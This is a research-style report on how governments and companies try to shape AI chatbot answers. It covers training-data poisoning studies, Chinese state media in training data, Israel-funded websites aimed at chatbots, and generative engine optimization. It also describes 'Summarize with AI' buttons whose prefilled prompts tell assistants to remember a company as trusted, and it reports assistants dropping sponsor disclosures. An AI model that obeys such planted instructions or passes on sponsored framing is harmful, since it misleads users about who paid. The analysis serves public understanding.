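A sponsor could also use an image model for product placement. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company could hide its logo in an attractive set of pictures and share the set online. People who fine-tune an image generator on those pictures then get the logo in their own images without asking. For example, a user who requests a photo of a backpack on a sunny hill might find the company's logo on the backpack. Jang and colleagues tested eight unfamiliar logos and six real ones, and report high success rates with no loss of image quality.

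The method works because image models tend to reproduce whatever recurs in their training pictures. In a preliminary test, the researchers trained a model on pictures of one toy with captions that did not mention it. When they then asked for scenes such as a campfire, the model put the toy in every picture. The logo experiments are closer to advertising than the gibberish experiments, but they measure how often a brand appears, not whether the model presents it as better than its rivals. They also depend on people choosing to train on the doctored pictures.

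### The Pravda network in Common Crawl

Outside the laboratory, researchers cannot control what a model is trained on, so they look for traces of known campaigns. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, searched the Common Crawl web archive for the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of articles. DFRLab reported in *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) that the archive held about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Even if all 40,000 were in a single monthly collection, they would make up only about 0.002% of it.

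DFRLab could not show that any model had learned from these pages. It tested for this by giving a model the opening of a known article and checking whether the model continued the article word for word. This test works best on models that have not been fine-tuned as chatbots, and few large models of that kind are public. DFRLab used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training data ends in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its articles.

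The method produced results for older material. Llama almost exactly reproduced a 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, that repeated a false claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce anything from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. Meta may have filtered those pages out, or Llama may have been trained on them without memorizing them. Text can still influence a model that cannot reproduce it, and reproducing an article does not mean the model would present its claims as true.

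DFRLab nevertheless predicts that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly skew" future answers, a stronger claim than its evidence supports. It also cites the 250-document study as evidence that a few documents can compromise the answers of very large and highly capable models. The models in that study had at most 13 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as the Llama model DFRLab tested, and the planted documents only made them produce gibberish after a trigger.

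One DFRLab finding does involve text that someone paid to distribute. Glassbridge is a network of Chinese public relations firms that republishes state media on its own sites. The pages DFRLab checked were empty in Common Crawl because their text loads only when a browser runs the page's code. The same technical detail may determine whether other paid websites, such as those about Israel, reach the archive. However, the press releases that Glassbridge sites carried for paying clients were ordinary text, and Llama could complete one almost word for word. That release advertised a documentary on the Iraq War by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. Press releases usually appear on many sites at once, so Llama may have learned this one somewhere else. The finding is still a good example of paid text ending up in a major model, but it does not show that the payment made Llama's ordinary answers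 more favorable to anyone.

### State media and answers in different languages

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature*, traced Chinese state media from training data to answers. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset derived from Common Crawl, for long passages from news articles scripted by the Chinese government and from articles in an official app that teaches President Xi Jinping's ideas. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, roughly 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning some political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

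Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Other sites had copied the material, so blocking official sites would miss most of it.

Waight and colleagues tested how scripted news affects a model by giving Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, additional pretraining on such articles and then fine-tuning it in English. After training on 6,400 articles, nearly 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's, where 50% would mean no difference. Random Chinese web pages and other state-controlled news on the same subjects had weaker effects. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy.

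This experiment is the clearest evidence here that planted text can produce favorable answers that survive fine-tuning. An ordinary training run might need more than 6,400 articles, because Llama 2 had been trained on relatively little Chinese text and the researchers added the articles in one concentrated batch at the end of pretraining. The fine-tuning was in English, so it may also have changed the model's Chinese answers less than fine-tuning in Chinese would have.

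Waight and colleagues found signs of a similar effect in commercial models. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, translated the answers into the same language, and had nine research assistants choose the one more favorable to China's government. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions not about China. The researchers also studied 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. Where the press was less free, models tended to be more favorable to the government in the local language than in English. According to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*, the main results also hold for newer models.

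The language comparisons show only correlation. People who write in Chinese may praise China more for reasons unrelated to scripted news, and no commercial model trained without the state's articles is available as a baseline. Waight and colleagues rely on agreement among the six parts of their study, which makes their explanation persuasive but leaves the size of the effect in commercial models unknown.

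The study also does not document anyone buying influence over a model. Margaret Roberts, a co-author, told UC San Diego that it is not evidence that governments control their media with chatbots in mind, or that AI companies wanted to please governments. The Chinese government coordinated these articles to influence people, and models were also trained on them.

Waight and colleagues expect institutions to have the most influence when they publish a lot, repeat the same phrases, and use a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mainly in one country. Few companies could meet those conditions in English. A camera maker, for example, would struggle to write a quarter of everything published about cameras. A company that dominates a small market in a less common language might come much closer to that share, as might one whose product is so new or specialized that hardly anyone else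 has written about it.

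## Israel's contracts to shape chatbot answers

Israel's government has paid American firms to publish websites aimed partly or mainly at chatbots, whereas China's government wrote its scripted news for people and AI models learned from it incidentally. US law requires such firms to file their contracts with the Justice Department, so anyone can look up who paid them and roughly how much. It is much harder to find out whether the websites changed any chatbot's answers.

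### The Clock Tower X contract

Clock Tower X is an Ohio company owned by Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. It signed a contract with Havas Media Germany, part of the French advertising group Havas, on September 8, 2025, and registered as a foreign agent ten days later, according to YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026). Havas was working for Israel's foreign ministry through LaPam, the Israeli government's advertising agency, so the Israeli state's money reached Parscale's company via Havas.

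The contract was worth $6 million, and most of its terms did not concern AI. Responsible Statecraft, the online magazine of the Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, reported that at least 80% of the content had to suit young adults on platforms such as TikTok and YouTube. Clock Tower X also had to reach 50 million impressions a month and include its messages in the programs of Salem Media, a conservative Christian broadcaster where Parscale is an executive. One item was the "deployment of websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". This wording is not standard, but Responsible Statecraft took it to mean websites that would influence how models such as ChatGPT present a topic.

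Clock Tower X set up a group of websites. Paxpoint covers Israel's commitment to peace, Allyvia argues that the alliance with Israel benefits Americans, and Fact Signal is a fact-checking site. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT into promoting pro-war* lists 11 sites, while other published counts go as low as seven.

Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* describes how Market Brew, a company in which Parscale's firm invests, designed the content. Its staff built an imitation AI platform and tested what it picked up from the sites. Well-sourced, tightly organized pages with a factual tone did best. Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots How to Talk About* reports that most of the sites had a few hundred visitors a month. Such low traffic is consistent with a campaign aimed at software, but also with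 ordinary websites that failed to find readers.

### From $6 million to $46.5 million

News reports have put the value of Clock Tower X's work at $6 million, $9 million, $15 million and $46.5 million. These figures could all be correct if there were three successive contracts.

| Contract | Terms | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First, September 2025 | Apparently four payments of $1.5 million | $6 million |
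| Second, by March 2026 | $6 million lump sum and $3 million for advertising | $9 million |
| Third, June 2026 | $4.5 million a month from April to October 2026 | $31.5 million |
| All three | | $46.5 million |

The Washington Examiner reported the $1.5 million monthly rate and the terms of the second contract. Together, the first two contracts would come to six payments totaling $15 million. This matches the Justice Department filings described in The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel sought to game* (2026), which record six installments totaling that amount between October 24, 2025, and March 3, 2026. Axios reported in April that Israel had paid $9 million, which equals the value of the second contract alone and may leave out the first.

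The terms of the third contract come from a document Clock Tower X (2026) filed in June. The $46.5 million is therefore a running total, and about two-thirds of it was money that Havas had agreed to pay but Clock Tower X had not reported receiving.

None of these sums shows how much was spent on influencing chatbots. The June contract describes each monthly fee only as "Digital Advertising". Cleveland-Stout and Sweet (2026) report in *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money to His Longtime* that Clock Tower X passed $13 million of the first $15 million to other firms. One recipient ran a mass texting campaign, and a Salem Media subsidiary received more than $500,000 for ads. The websites may have cost only a small part of the total.

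### The Hanover Institute

Havas also hired Piro, a New York media production company. When Piro (2026) registered as a foreign agent on June 2, it named Havas Media Germany, acting for LaPam, as its client. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes a $900,000 invoice, dated April 30, for audience research, scriptwriting, production and distribution. A second document covers another $100,000 for two more months of work. 404 Media dates this document June 20, but Everything-PR (2026) and The Jerusalem Post date it July 20, which is more likely because Piro filed it on July 29.

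Piro created a website for the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which looks like an American think tank but apparently has no legal existence. The site lists no address, staff or authors. The Guardian counted 124 reports published there from August 6 to 14, 2026, totaling more than 560,000 words. Piro published 73 of them in two days.

AI software probably wrote most of the text, based on results from two detection programs, though such programs make mistakes. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) describes a test in which one program flagged 11 of 12 reports as AI-written with high confidence and the twelfth with moderate confidence. The other program flagged all three reports that 404 Media checked as AI-written, apart from their bibliographies.

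Unlike Clock Tower X, Piro did not say in its agreement that it would try to influence AI. The evidence that it intended to is circumstantial but strong. Piro advertises a service called AI Story Optimization, for which it writes content "engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility". It built the site on Res, a platform that helps companies get cited by chatbots, and the founder of Res registered as Piro's subcontractor on July 22. The site also had an llms.txt file, which describes a website's contents for AI systems and gives instructions for reading it. At first this was Res's standard file, which did not mention Hanover.

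The reports seem designed to match what people ask chatbots. All but one of the headlines open with a question, such as "Is Anti-Zionism Antisemitism?" The Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias* (2026) is typical. It starts with a list of key findings, uses more questions as section headings and ends with frequently asked questions. This format provides many short passages that a chatbot could use to answer a user's question.

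That report also shows that a scholarly appearance is a poor guide to quality. Its opening paragraph says that attempts to draw biased content from six AI models succeeded between 0% and 76% of the time, with an average of 75.7%. The six rates it later lists average 51%. The opening combines the range for antisemitic content with an average for eight kinds of bias. A careful reader could notice the problem, but someone who saw only a chatbot's summary of the opening probably would not.

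The Guardian found that the reports consistently framed evidence about the war in ways that blunted criticism of Israel. Twenty answered accusations of genocide or apartheid by noting that no court had reached a verdict. Fifty-five attributed casualty or aid figures to "a party to the events", a caveat applied to Israeli as well as Palestinian figures. Not every report followed the Israeli government's position. One called foreign funding of universities a weak explanation for antisemitic incidents, although Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu has promoted that explanation.

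Porath (2026) notes in *Israel’s flailing chatbot army* that the site originally included a claim that it had no external funding. Hanover later changed the page and added that the claim "was true when it was written". That statement is hard to reconcile with the April invoice and Piro's registration in June. In September, Thakker (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that another Israel-funded site appeared to be written for chatbots.

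### What the Foreign Agents Registration Act requires

Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) in 1938 in response to foreign propaganda before the Second World War. FARA.us' *What is FARA?* explains that the law relies on disclosure. A firm may promote a foreign government's views to Americans but must do so openly.

A firm that does political or publicity work for a foreign government, directly or through a company such as Havas, must register with the Justice Department within ten days of becoming an agent and before it starts work. It must also file its contracts and any changes to them, report its payments, and submit copies of the material it distributes. All of these filings are public. Clock Tower X filed new material every few days in the summer of 2026, and Piro filed Hanover's reports.

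Each item must also carry a notice. Hanover's pages end with a notice that Piro distributes the material for Havas on behalf of LaPam, and that the Justice Department has more information. Clock Tower X's sites have a similar notice naming the State of Israel.

Both firms registered, but the filings do not show the whole campaign. Until October 31, 2025, Havas's American subsidiary was registered and had to itemize what it received from its German sister company for the Israeli account. It ended its registration a week after the German company first paid Clock Tower X. The German company does not have to file because FARA treats it as the foreign client. The Guardian had to reconstruct the campaign from the separate filings of five American firms that named Havas. It found no published Israeli contract with Havas for the period of these payments.

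FARA also depends on firms registering. If a firm never registered, reporters would have no public contract to find. The government has put less effort into enforcing the law. Saul Ewing's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026), a law firm's annual review, describes reduced enforcement as the theme of 2025, when the attorney general disbanded the task force on foreign influence.

FARA requires the hired firm to attach the notice. It has no equivalent of the FCC's foreign-sponsor rule for an AI developer whose assistant summarizes a sponsored page, and the developer is not working for the foreign government. A firm can therefore comply fully with FARA while the person reading the chatbot's answer never learns who paid.

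### Whether assistants passed the notice on

Drop Site asked five assistants for the latest news from Paxpoint to test whether they would pass on the notice. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned that the site was part of an Israeli campaign, but Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot did not. All five were asked about the same site, which had the notice at the bottom of its pages, so the difference presumably came from how the companies had built their assistants.

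Drop Site's test was easier than ordinary use because the question named Paxpoint, which gave the assistants a reason to describe what kind of site it was. When someone asks about military aid, Paxpoint may be one of ten pages the answer draws on, and even the assistants that passed the test might not mention its sponsor. Answers also vary from one run to the next, so one comparison cannot show how often each assistant leaves the sponsor out.

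Drop Site asked Perplexity a more natural question, whether enhancing military cooperation with Israel was beneficial for the United States. Perplexity answered "Yes" and listed Allyvia as its top source, without indicating that a foreign government had paid for the site. A Perplexity spokesperson told Drop Site that the product provides citations and links so people can go to the original text and reach their own conclusions (Correio do Brasil's *Israel investe milhões para influenciar respostas de IA sobre Gaza* (2026) carries the reply in Portuguese). Nick Cleveland-Stout, a Quincy Institute researcher who reported on both campaigns, doubted that many people do this. Even those who click may not scroll to the bottom of the page.

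ChatGPT gave a more useful warning about Hanover. When The Guardian asked for the institute's new research, ChatGPT linked to four reports but said there was "significant controversy" over Hanover's funding and purpose, and also linked to the Quincy Institute's reporting. Journalists had already exposed the site by then, so ChatGPT could draw on their articles. For a less prominent sponsored site, the only disclosure of the payment would be the site's own notice.

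### Citations and changed answers

Early tests found no sign that the campaign was working. In April 2026 Axios asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas in language taken from one of Clock Tower X's sites, and the answer cited none of those sites. The Washington Examiner tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and none of them cited the sites either. Anthropic told the paper that Claude's search results can vary because they come through another company's infrastructure, and that Anthropic works to make low-quality sources less likely to appear. Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were using information from the sites, but declined to provide data.

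Later tests did produce citations. Drop Site got them from Perplexity and Copilot in July. According to Calcalist's *Israel is trying to shape what AI chatbots say about Gaza* (2026), Politico found in August that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited Hanover when asked about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism. These results do not contradict the earlier ones, because the reporters used different assistants, questions and dates. They show that assistants can cite a sponsored site, but not how often they do.

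A citation also does not show that the sponsored page changed the answer. Perplexity might have answered "Yes" from other sources without Allyvia, since many American politicians and analysts favor military cooperation with Israel. None of these news organizations reported comparing answers with and without the sponsored page.

Israeli officials also have doubts about their spending on public diplomacy. One told the news site Ynet that the government had "paid a lot of money, but the situation only got worse". Pew found that 60% of Americans had an unfavorable view of Israel in 2026, up from 53% a year earlier. Such polls are weak evidence of the websites' effect, because people had many other reasons to change their minds about Israel, and opinion might have fallen further without the campaign.

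### From the web archive to a model

All of these tests concerned retrieval. Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, also described the company's goal as making information more likely to be retrieved. Text in a model's training data could keep influencing answers after Israel took the sites down, and the answers would not cite it.

The Guardian counted 294 appearances of Clock Tower X's sites in Common Crawl's July 2026 collection, equal to about 0.000015% of the pages in a typical month. Hanover's reports went online too late to be included.

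According to Responsible Statecraft, Drop Site found that several chatbots, particularly Copilot and Gemini, had been "successfully trained" on Clock Tower X's sites. The published evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. As with the Pravda network, finding pages in the archive shows only that a developer could have trained on them. Drop Site also cited the 250-document study, but the documents planted in that study contained gibberish rather than a view on Gaza.

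Israel is also a difficult subject to influence this way. Waight and colleagues expect planted text to matter most where other text is scarce, and there is an enormous amount of English writing about Israel and the Palestinians. They also expect repetition to help, and Hanover cited one study of antisemitic Facebook comments 454 times, including in reports on land registration and the blockade of Gaza. But its 124 reports are still a small part of the text on the subject that a model is trained on.

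If the text did affect a model, the notice would be even less likely to reach users. Software that prepares web pages for training is usually designed to remove menus, footers and other text that repeats across a site, so it may remove the notice and keep the article. Even a model trained on the notice would not necessarily associate it with a claim the model repeated months later.

### The defense and the criticism

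When the Washington Examiner asked Parscale about the sites, he replied that the newspaper had not "uncovered" anything, because his company had disclosed them in its FARA filings. He said the sites corrected false claims by Iran that news outlets had failed to check, and he rejected the description "foreign influence campaign". Daniel Rosenberg, Piro's co-founder, said the firm was putting accurate, sourced facts on the public record. Israel's foreign ministry denied conducting influence operations in the United States and said it carefully obeyed American law.

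Parscale also thought that AI systems relied mainly on anti-Israel sources. Some evidence suggests that other governments' media already feature prominently in chatbot answers. The Washington Free Beacon found that Al Jazeera, which it describes as controlled by Qatar, was one of the two sources leading chatbots used most on the conflict. On this view, Israel is paying to correct an imbalance. But readers can recognize Al Jazeera as a news organization, while few would know who runs Allyvia.

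Hanover also defended leaving its researchers unnamed, saying that research should be judged by its sources, that the subject attracts harassment, and that the notice on every page identifies the firm responsible. Harassment is a reasonable concern and explains why the researchers are anonymous, but it doesn't explain why an advertising campaign needed to look like a research institute.

Critics object mainly to that disguise and to the choice of target. Craig Holman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told the Washington Examiner that he had never before heard of a lobbying interest manipulating search results. Cleveland-Stout said that Hanover "succeeds in masquerading as very academic", but that much of it made no sense on closer reading. Margaret DeReus of the pro-Palestinian Institute for Middle East Understanding called the effort a disinformation machine.

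Parscale is right that his company disclosed its work, and reporters could describe it in detail because the filings are public. But the disclosures appear in Justice Department filings and at the bottom of the sites' pages, where people who ask a chatbot about Gaza usually don't see them. The sites' accuracy would not make up for that. Someone could accept every fact on Allyvia and still want to know that Israel's government had paid for it, particularly when asking whether the United States should give Israel more military help.

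## Paid product pages and the answers built from them

When an assistant recommends an air fryer, it has often retrieved reviews from publishers that earn money from the products they cover. Reputable publishers disclose this on the page, as Israel's contractors did on theirs. In both cases, the assistant usually leaves out the disclosure when it turns the page into an answer.

### From the payment to the answer

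Suppose an air fryer maker offers a review site a commission on every sale that starts with a click on the site's link. This arrangement, called affiliate marketing, pays for many of the web's "best air fryer" articles. The site ranks the fryer second out of ten and says at the top of the article that it may earn a commission. Under the FTC's Endorsement Guides, the site, the maker and any agency that arranged the deal have some responsibility for disclosing the connection.

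A shopper then asks an assistant for a good air fryer. The assistant retrieves the article along with others, names the fryer and links to the page. The assistant's developer received no money, and the Guides don't clearly require it to repeat the site's disclosure. Pachal (2026) writes in *Sponsored labels in AI answers miss the bigger trust problem* that such disclosures almost never reach the answer. OpenAI has provided links so that users can check sources themselves, but few people seem to do so. Pachal cites a Pew study in which Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary on 1% of visits.

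Without the click, the review site also loses its commission. Owen's *Affiliate publishers are trying to put a price on AI influence* (2026) describes this as a new problem for publishers whose articles affect purchases without earning anything. A flat fee for including a product would solve the problem but give the site a reason to favor one maker. A site that earns commission on all ten fryers has less reason to care which one sells.

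Some publishers already sell placements meant for AI. AI Search Optimization's *The Rented Citation*, a newsletter article by the head of an e-commerce agency, describes a joint venture of three German publishing houses that writes lists and comparisons mainly for AI systems to read. Such programs cost from a few thousand to the high tens of thousands a year. One publisher claimed that a three-month campaign raised citations of its own sites by about 25%, but that increase doesn't show that assistants recommended the client more often.

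A disclosure can also be missing from the start. Minuttia and Convex Works' *Self-Promotional Content Data Study* put 18,084 software questions to Google Search and five AI products. Between 34% and 47% of the "best software" lists they cited came from a company that sold one of the listed products. Of these lists, 87% ranked the company's own product first, and only 16% clearly disclosed the connection. This is self-promotion rather than paid influence, because no publisher took money. A visitor to the company's site can see whose site it is, but someone reading an assistant's answer may see only a small source label.

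### What generative engine optimization changes

Generative engine optimization means writing and placing web content so that AI assistants retrieve, cite or repeat it. Consultants often advise companies to add statistics, quotations, question-and-answer blocks, summary boxes and tags that describe the page to software. Much of this is ordinary editing, and a company can do it without paying anyone for a mention.

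Aggarwal and colleagues named the practice in a paper first released in 2023. Martinez (2026) explains in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* that they took 10,000 questions and gave GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, the top five Google results for each. They then rewrote one of the five pages in nine ways and measured how much of the answer the model attributed to it, giving more weight to text near the beginning of the answer. Adding quotations raised the page's average share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of about 41%. Stuffing the page with keywords lowered the share to 17.7%.

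Marketers often turn this result into a promise of 40% more visibility in ChatGPT. But the researchers had already handed the page to the model, and a real page has to be found first. The chance that an assistant cites a page is a product of three probabilities:

P(cited) = P(assistant searches) × P(page retrieved, given a search) × P(page cited, given retrieval)

Suppose an assistant searches the web for half of all questions, retrieves a certain page in 20% of those searches, and cites it 10% of the times it retrieves it. The page is then cited in 1% of answers. Rewriting the page might raise its citation rate to 14%, a 40% improvement. But if the rewrite also lowers the retrieval rate to 14%, the page is cited in 0.98% of answers, slightly less often than before.

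Martinez describes SAGEO Arena, a test system that had to find pages among 171,003 documents before citing them. Rewriting the body text reduced final citations by about 6%. C-SEO Bench, another test, covered 54 combinations of rewriting method and subject area, only three of which produced a significant improvement. Gains shrank as more competitors used the same methods, as one would expect when they share the space in one answer.

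The usual advice does no better on current assistants. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) collected 158,099 answers about home internet service and a specialized kind of business software, using ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days. In the internet data, pages with a question-and-answer block received 18.1% more citations than pages without one. Among pages on the same website, those with a block received 3.4% fewer, a difference that could have been due to chance. Popular websites use these blocks more often, so a consultant who compares pages across the web can mistake the effect of a site's popularity for the effect of the block. Pages whose titles and paragraphs closely matched users' questions did receive more citations than other pages on the same site.

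Whether a page was retrieved mattered more than anything on it. On average, ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question and cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages its search ranked first but only 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th. Chen and Koudas used small models through the companies' programming interfaces, so the consumer apps may behave differently.

They found that when ChatGPT cited an outside page naming one of the little-known software companies, the odds that its answer also named the company were 39.7 times higher. For the large internet providers, the odds were only 4.2 times higher. The comparison doesn't prove that the page caused the mention, but it suggests that obscure brands have the most to gain from paying for a mention. Waight and colleagues expect the same pattern for text planted in training data.

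Looking for payments behind the cited pages would still miss some influence. In 46% of the cases where ChatGPT named an internet provider that the user had not mentioned, none of the cited pages named that provider. The model may have learned the name in training.

### Honest editing, fake reviews and planted instructions

Martinez proposes four tests to separate honest optimization from manipulation. The facts and their qualifications must remain true, the statistics and reviews must be genuine, the page must contain no hidden commands to a model, and it must disclose its commercial purpose without inventing faults in competitors. An air fryer maker that adds an accurate cooking time under a clear heading passes all four. A paid place in a ranking can also pass if the ranking is truthful and the publisher discloses the payment. Even when the page passes, an assistant may omit the disclosure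 from its answer, which would then fail the fourth test.

Fake reviews fail the test of authenticity, and companies now have another reason to buy them, since having more reviews may help a company appear in AI answers. Gülen (2026) reports that the review site Trustpilot examined 800,000 AI answers and found that companies without an account appeared in 1% of them, compared with more than 75% for companies with over 80 reviews. Trustpilot has an interest in this result, and well-known companies collect more reviews anyway. But a company that took the numbers at face value might still try to get 80 reviews quickly.

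Other attempts plant claims where little else contradicts them. PPC Land describes a July 2025 test by Reboot Online Marketing in which pages on abandoned, poorly regarded web domains changed ChatGPT's and Perplexity's answers within days. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes how a BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell people that he was a champion hot dog eater, a claim he had made up. The camera experiment on Bing's assistant showed that hidden or manipulative text can also affect answers about products with real competitors.

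Some companies try to leave an instruction in the user's own assistant. Microsoft (2026) found websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the visitor's assistant with a prewritten request. Besides asking for a summary, the request told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or, in some cases, to recommend it first. Many assistants keep notes about a user between conversations, so a successful request could affect advice weeks later. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed web links from email traffic and found 50 such prompts from 31 companies. All were real businesses, some in health and finance.

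Microsoft counted attempts but not how often they changed a recommendation. It says their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some reported methods no longer worked on its own assistant, Copilot. A disclosure rule would do little here, because the company behind an attempt may have paid nobody and the user delivered the instruction unknowingly. Better security, and memory settings that people can inspect, are more promising remedies.

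### The GetCited study

The most detailed count of commercial pages behind shopping answers comes from GetCited, a Berlin agency that places comparison articles on media sites to get assistants to recommend its clients. Rijo (2026) reports in *86% of AI best-product answers cite a commercial source, GetCited finds* that GetCited and DataPulse Research wrote 3,334 English questions, such as which pet insurance is recommended by experts. In April 2026, an analytics platform put the questions to ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview, the summary Google shows above its search results.

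Software then loaded the cited pages in a full browser and searched them for 22 markers of commercial content. Of the 106,758 citations it could match to a page, 25.4% led to a page with a disclosed commercial interest. Most of these pages had affiliate disclosures (21.4% of all citations). Partner content notices appeared on 2.9% and advertising labels on 1.8%, while 2.0% led to shopping sections of news sites that the researchers had identified by hand. Some pages fell into more than one group.

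| Assistant | Average matched sources per answer | Citations leading to a commercial page | Answers citing at least one | Answers citing mostly such pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 19 | 22.5% | 91% | 5% |
| Google AI Overview | 9 | 23.6% | 77% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 10 | 31.1% | 89% | 17% |

Across the three assistants, 86% of answers cited at least one commercial page. This share is high partly because the average answer cited 12 or 13 pages. If only one page in ten were commercial and assistants chose pages at random, about 73% of answers would still cite at least one. The last column of the table, which ranges from 5% to 17%, better shows how heavily answers depend on commercial pages.

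The 25.4% figure could be too high or too low. The software wrongly counted some phrases, such as "employer-sponsored plans", as advertising labels, but it also missed any payment that a publisher didn't disclose in a form the software could read. Counting each page once, however many answers cited it, lowers the share to 20.5%.

Although GetCited has a clear interest in persuading brands that comparison articles feed AI answers, its count deserves consideration because it described the method in some detail. The 21.4% figure for affiliate pages looks fairly solid, since more than 95% of the affiliate disclosures checked against a hand-verified set were real. But GetCited did not test whether the commercial pages changed any recommendation, which is what its clients would be paying for. It also needed a baseline for how many of the available reviews come from affiliate sites. If those sites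 publish most of the web's air fryer reviews, assistants that cite them a quarter of the time may not be favoring them.

### Why another count found only 0.3%

Muck Rack, which sells public relations software, analyzed more than 25 million links from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and classified 0.3% as paid or advertorial content. TechIntelPro's *Muck Rack May 2026 Study* (2026) reports that 84% were "earned media", a category that includes journalism, academic research and government data.

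Most of the difference comes from how the two companies treat affiliate articles. Muck Rack's source categories in an earlier edition included press releases, company blogs and social media but not affiliate pages, so a review that earns commission could count as journalism. Without affiliate pages and shopping sections, GetCited's figure falls to at most 4.7% (partner content plus advertising labels).

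That is still more than ten times Muck Rack's figure. Different questions probably explain part of the remaining gap. GetCited asked only what to buy, while Muck Rack also asked about industry trends and how to do things. People who ask how to treat a headache are less likely to see an affiliate article than people who ask for the best headphones.

Other industry figures vary just as much:

- LQ Digital, a marketing firm, classed 18.7% of cited publishers as "influenceable", meaning that a brand could obtain coverage through an affiliate relationship or a placement.
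- In a 12-week analysis by the company XFunnel, affiliate content stayed below 10% of citations, according to MediaPost.
- Yext, which helps brands manage their visibility, attributed 86% of citations to sources that brands control, including their listings on other sites, as Russell reports in *First-party websites, product listings dominate AI search citations*.

Each of these firms counted something different, and Muck Rack's and Yext's results each favor what that company sells. Sources classed as "earned" may also be paid. In a small test of Google's AI Overviews, the Medill Spiegel Research Center at Northwestern University found that 84% of earned sources were affiliate channels or publishers.

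AI Search Optimization concludes from the 0.3% that assistants discount pages they can recognize as advertising, so a paid placement works only if the publisher hides the payment. The figure alone is not enough to establish this, because nobody knows how many advertorials the assistants could have cited. A randomized experiment by researchers at Columbia and Yale provides better support. According to Findcraft's *AI Agents Penalise Sponsored Content. Now What?*, a "sponsored" tag made AI shopping agents 11% to 21% less likely to choose a product.

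That experiment concerned tags on products. Assistants often cite affiliate pages, so disclosures in articles do not seem to prevent citation. But if a "sponsored" label does reduce a page's influence, the publisher has a reason to make the label hard for software to read. The newsletter reports that Google's spam policy has treated disguised placements as manipulation of AI answers since May 2026, so hiding the payment is also risky.

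### Would a label on nearly every answer help?

Pachal uses the GetCited study to argue against labels. If assistants passed on every commercial disclosure, nearly every shopping answer would have a label, and people would learn nothing from it. They might also think that the sponsor had paid the assistant's developer. Pachal compares the assistant to a researcher the user has hired to read everything and allow for bias, and few people would ask such a researcher to label every brochure.

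The objection is persuasive against using the same label for every commercial tie. "This answer may draw on commercial sources" would appear almost everywhere and would not help anyone choose an air fryer. But a label could specify the tie. Readers have different reasons for caution when a site earns a commission on any of ten products, when a brand has paid for first place, and when the seller wrote the list. A label such as "This ranking comes from a site that Brand X paid" would also make clear that the site, not the developer, received the money.

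Using separate labels for different kinds of payment would make some of them much rarer. GetCited's figures imply that a label only for partner content and advertising would appear on about 45% of answers if such pages were spread at random, and on fewer if they cluster around certain products. A label for answers that rely mostly on commercial pages would appear on 5% to 17%, depending on the assistant. An assistant could also label the recommended product instead of the whole answer, so that the nine fryers nobody had paid to promote carried no label.

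The comparison with a hired researcher assumes that assistants are good at judging their sources. Landymore describes a test by the company Podqi, which asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from about 151 brands. Between 4% and 15% of their answers showed shops that impersonated a retailer, used the name of a defunct one or sold imitations. Of those answers, 57% recommended the risky shop and 9% warned the user against it. Assistants that miss a fake shop this often may also miss that a real review site was paid to move an air fryer from fourth place to first.

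## Licensing deals between AI developers and publishers

In a licensing deal, the AI developer pays the publisher, unlike in payola, where the record company pays the station. The developer gets the right to use the publisher's articles for training, retrieval or both. But the publisher may also get a better chance of appearing in the assistant's answers, an advantage that brands and governments pay for. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) puts the number of deals between rights holders and AI companies at about 280 by April 2026.

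### Fees, links and display

OpenAI has offered some publishers a fixed fee for training on their archives and a variable fee based on how much users engage with their content in ChatGPT, according to Marshall's *Key questions around OpenAI’s licensing deals with publishers*. Dotdash Meredith, the owner of *People* magazine, has such a contract. The fixed payment is $16 million a year and the variable part is calculated afterwards, according to heise online's *OpenAI pays Dotdash Meredith more than 16 million for data*. News Corp's deal with OpenAI could be worth $250 million over five years, partly in credits for using OpenAI's products.

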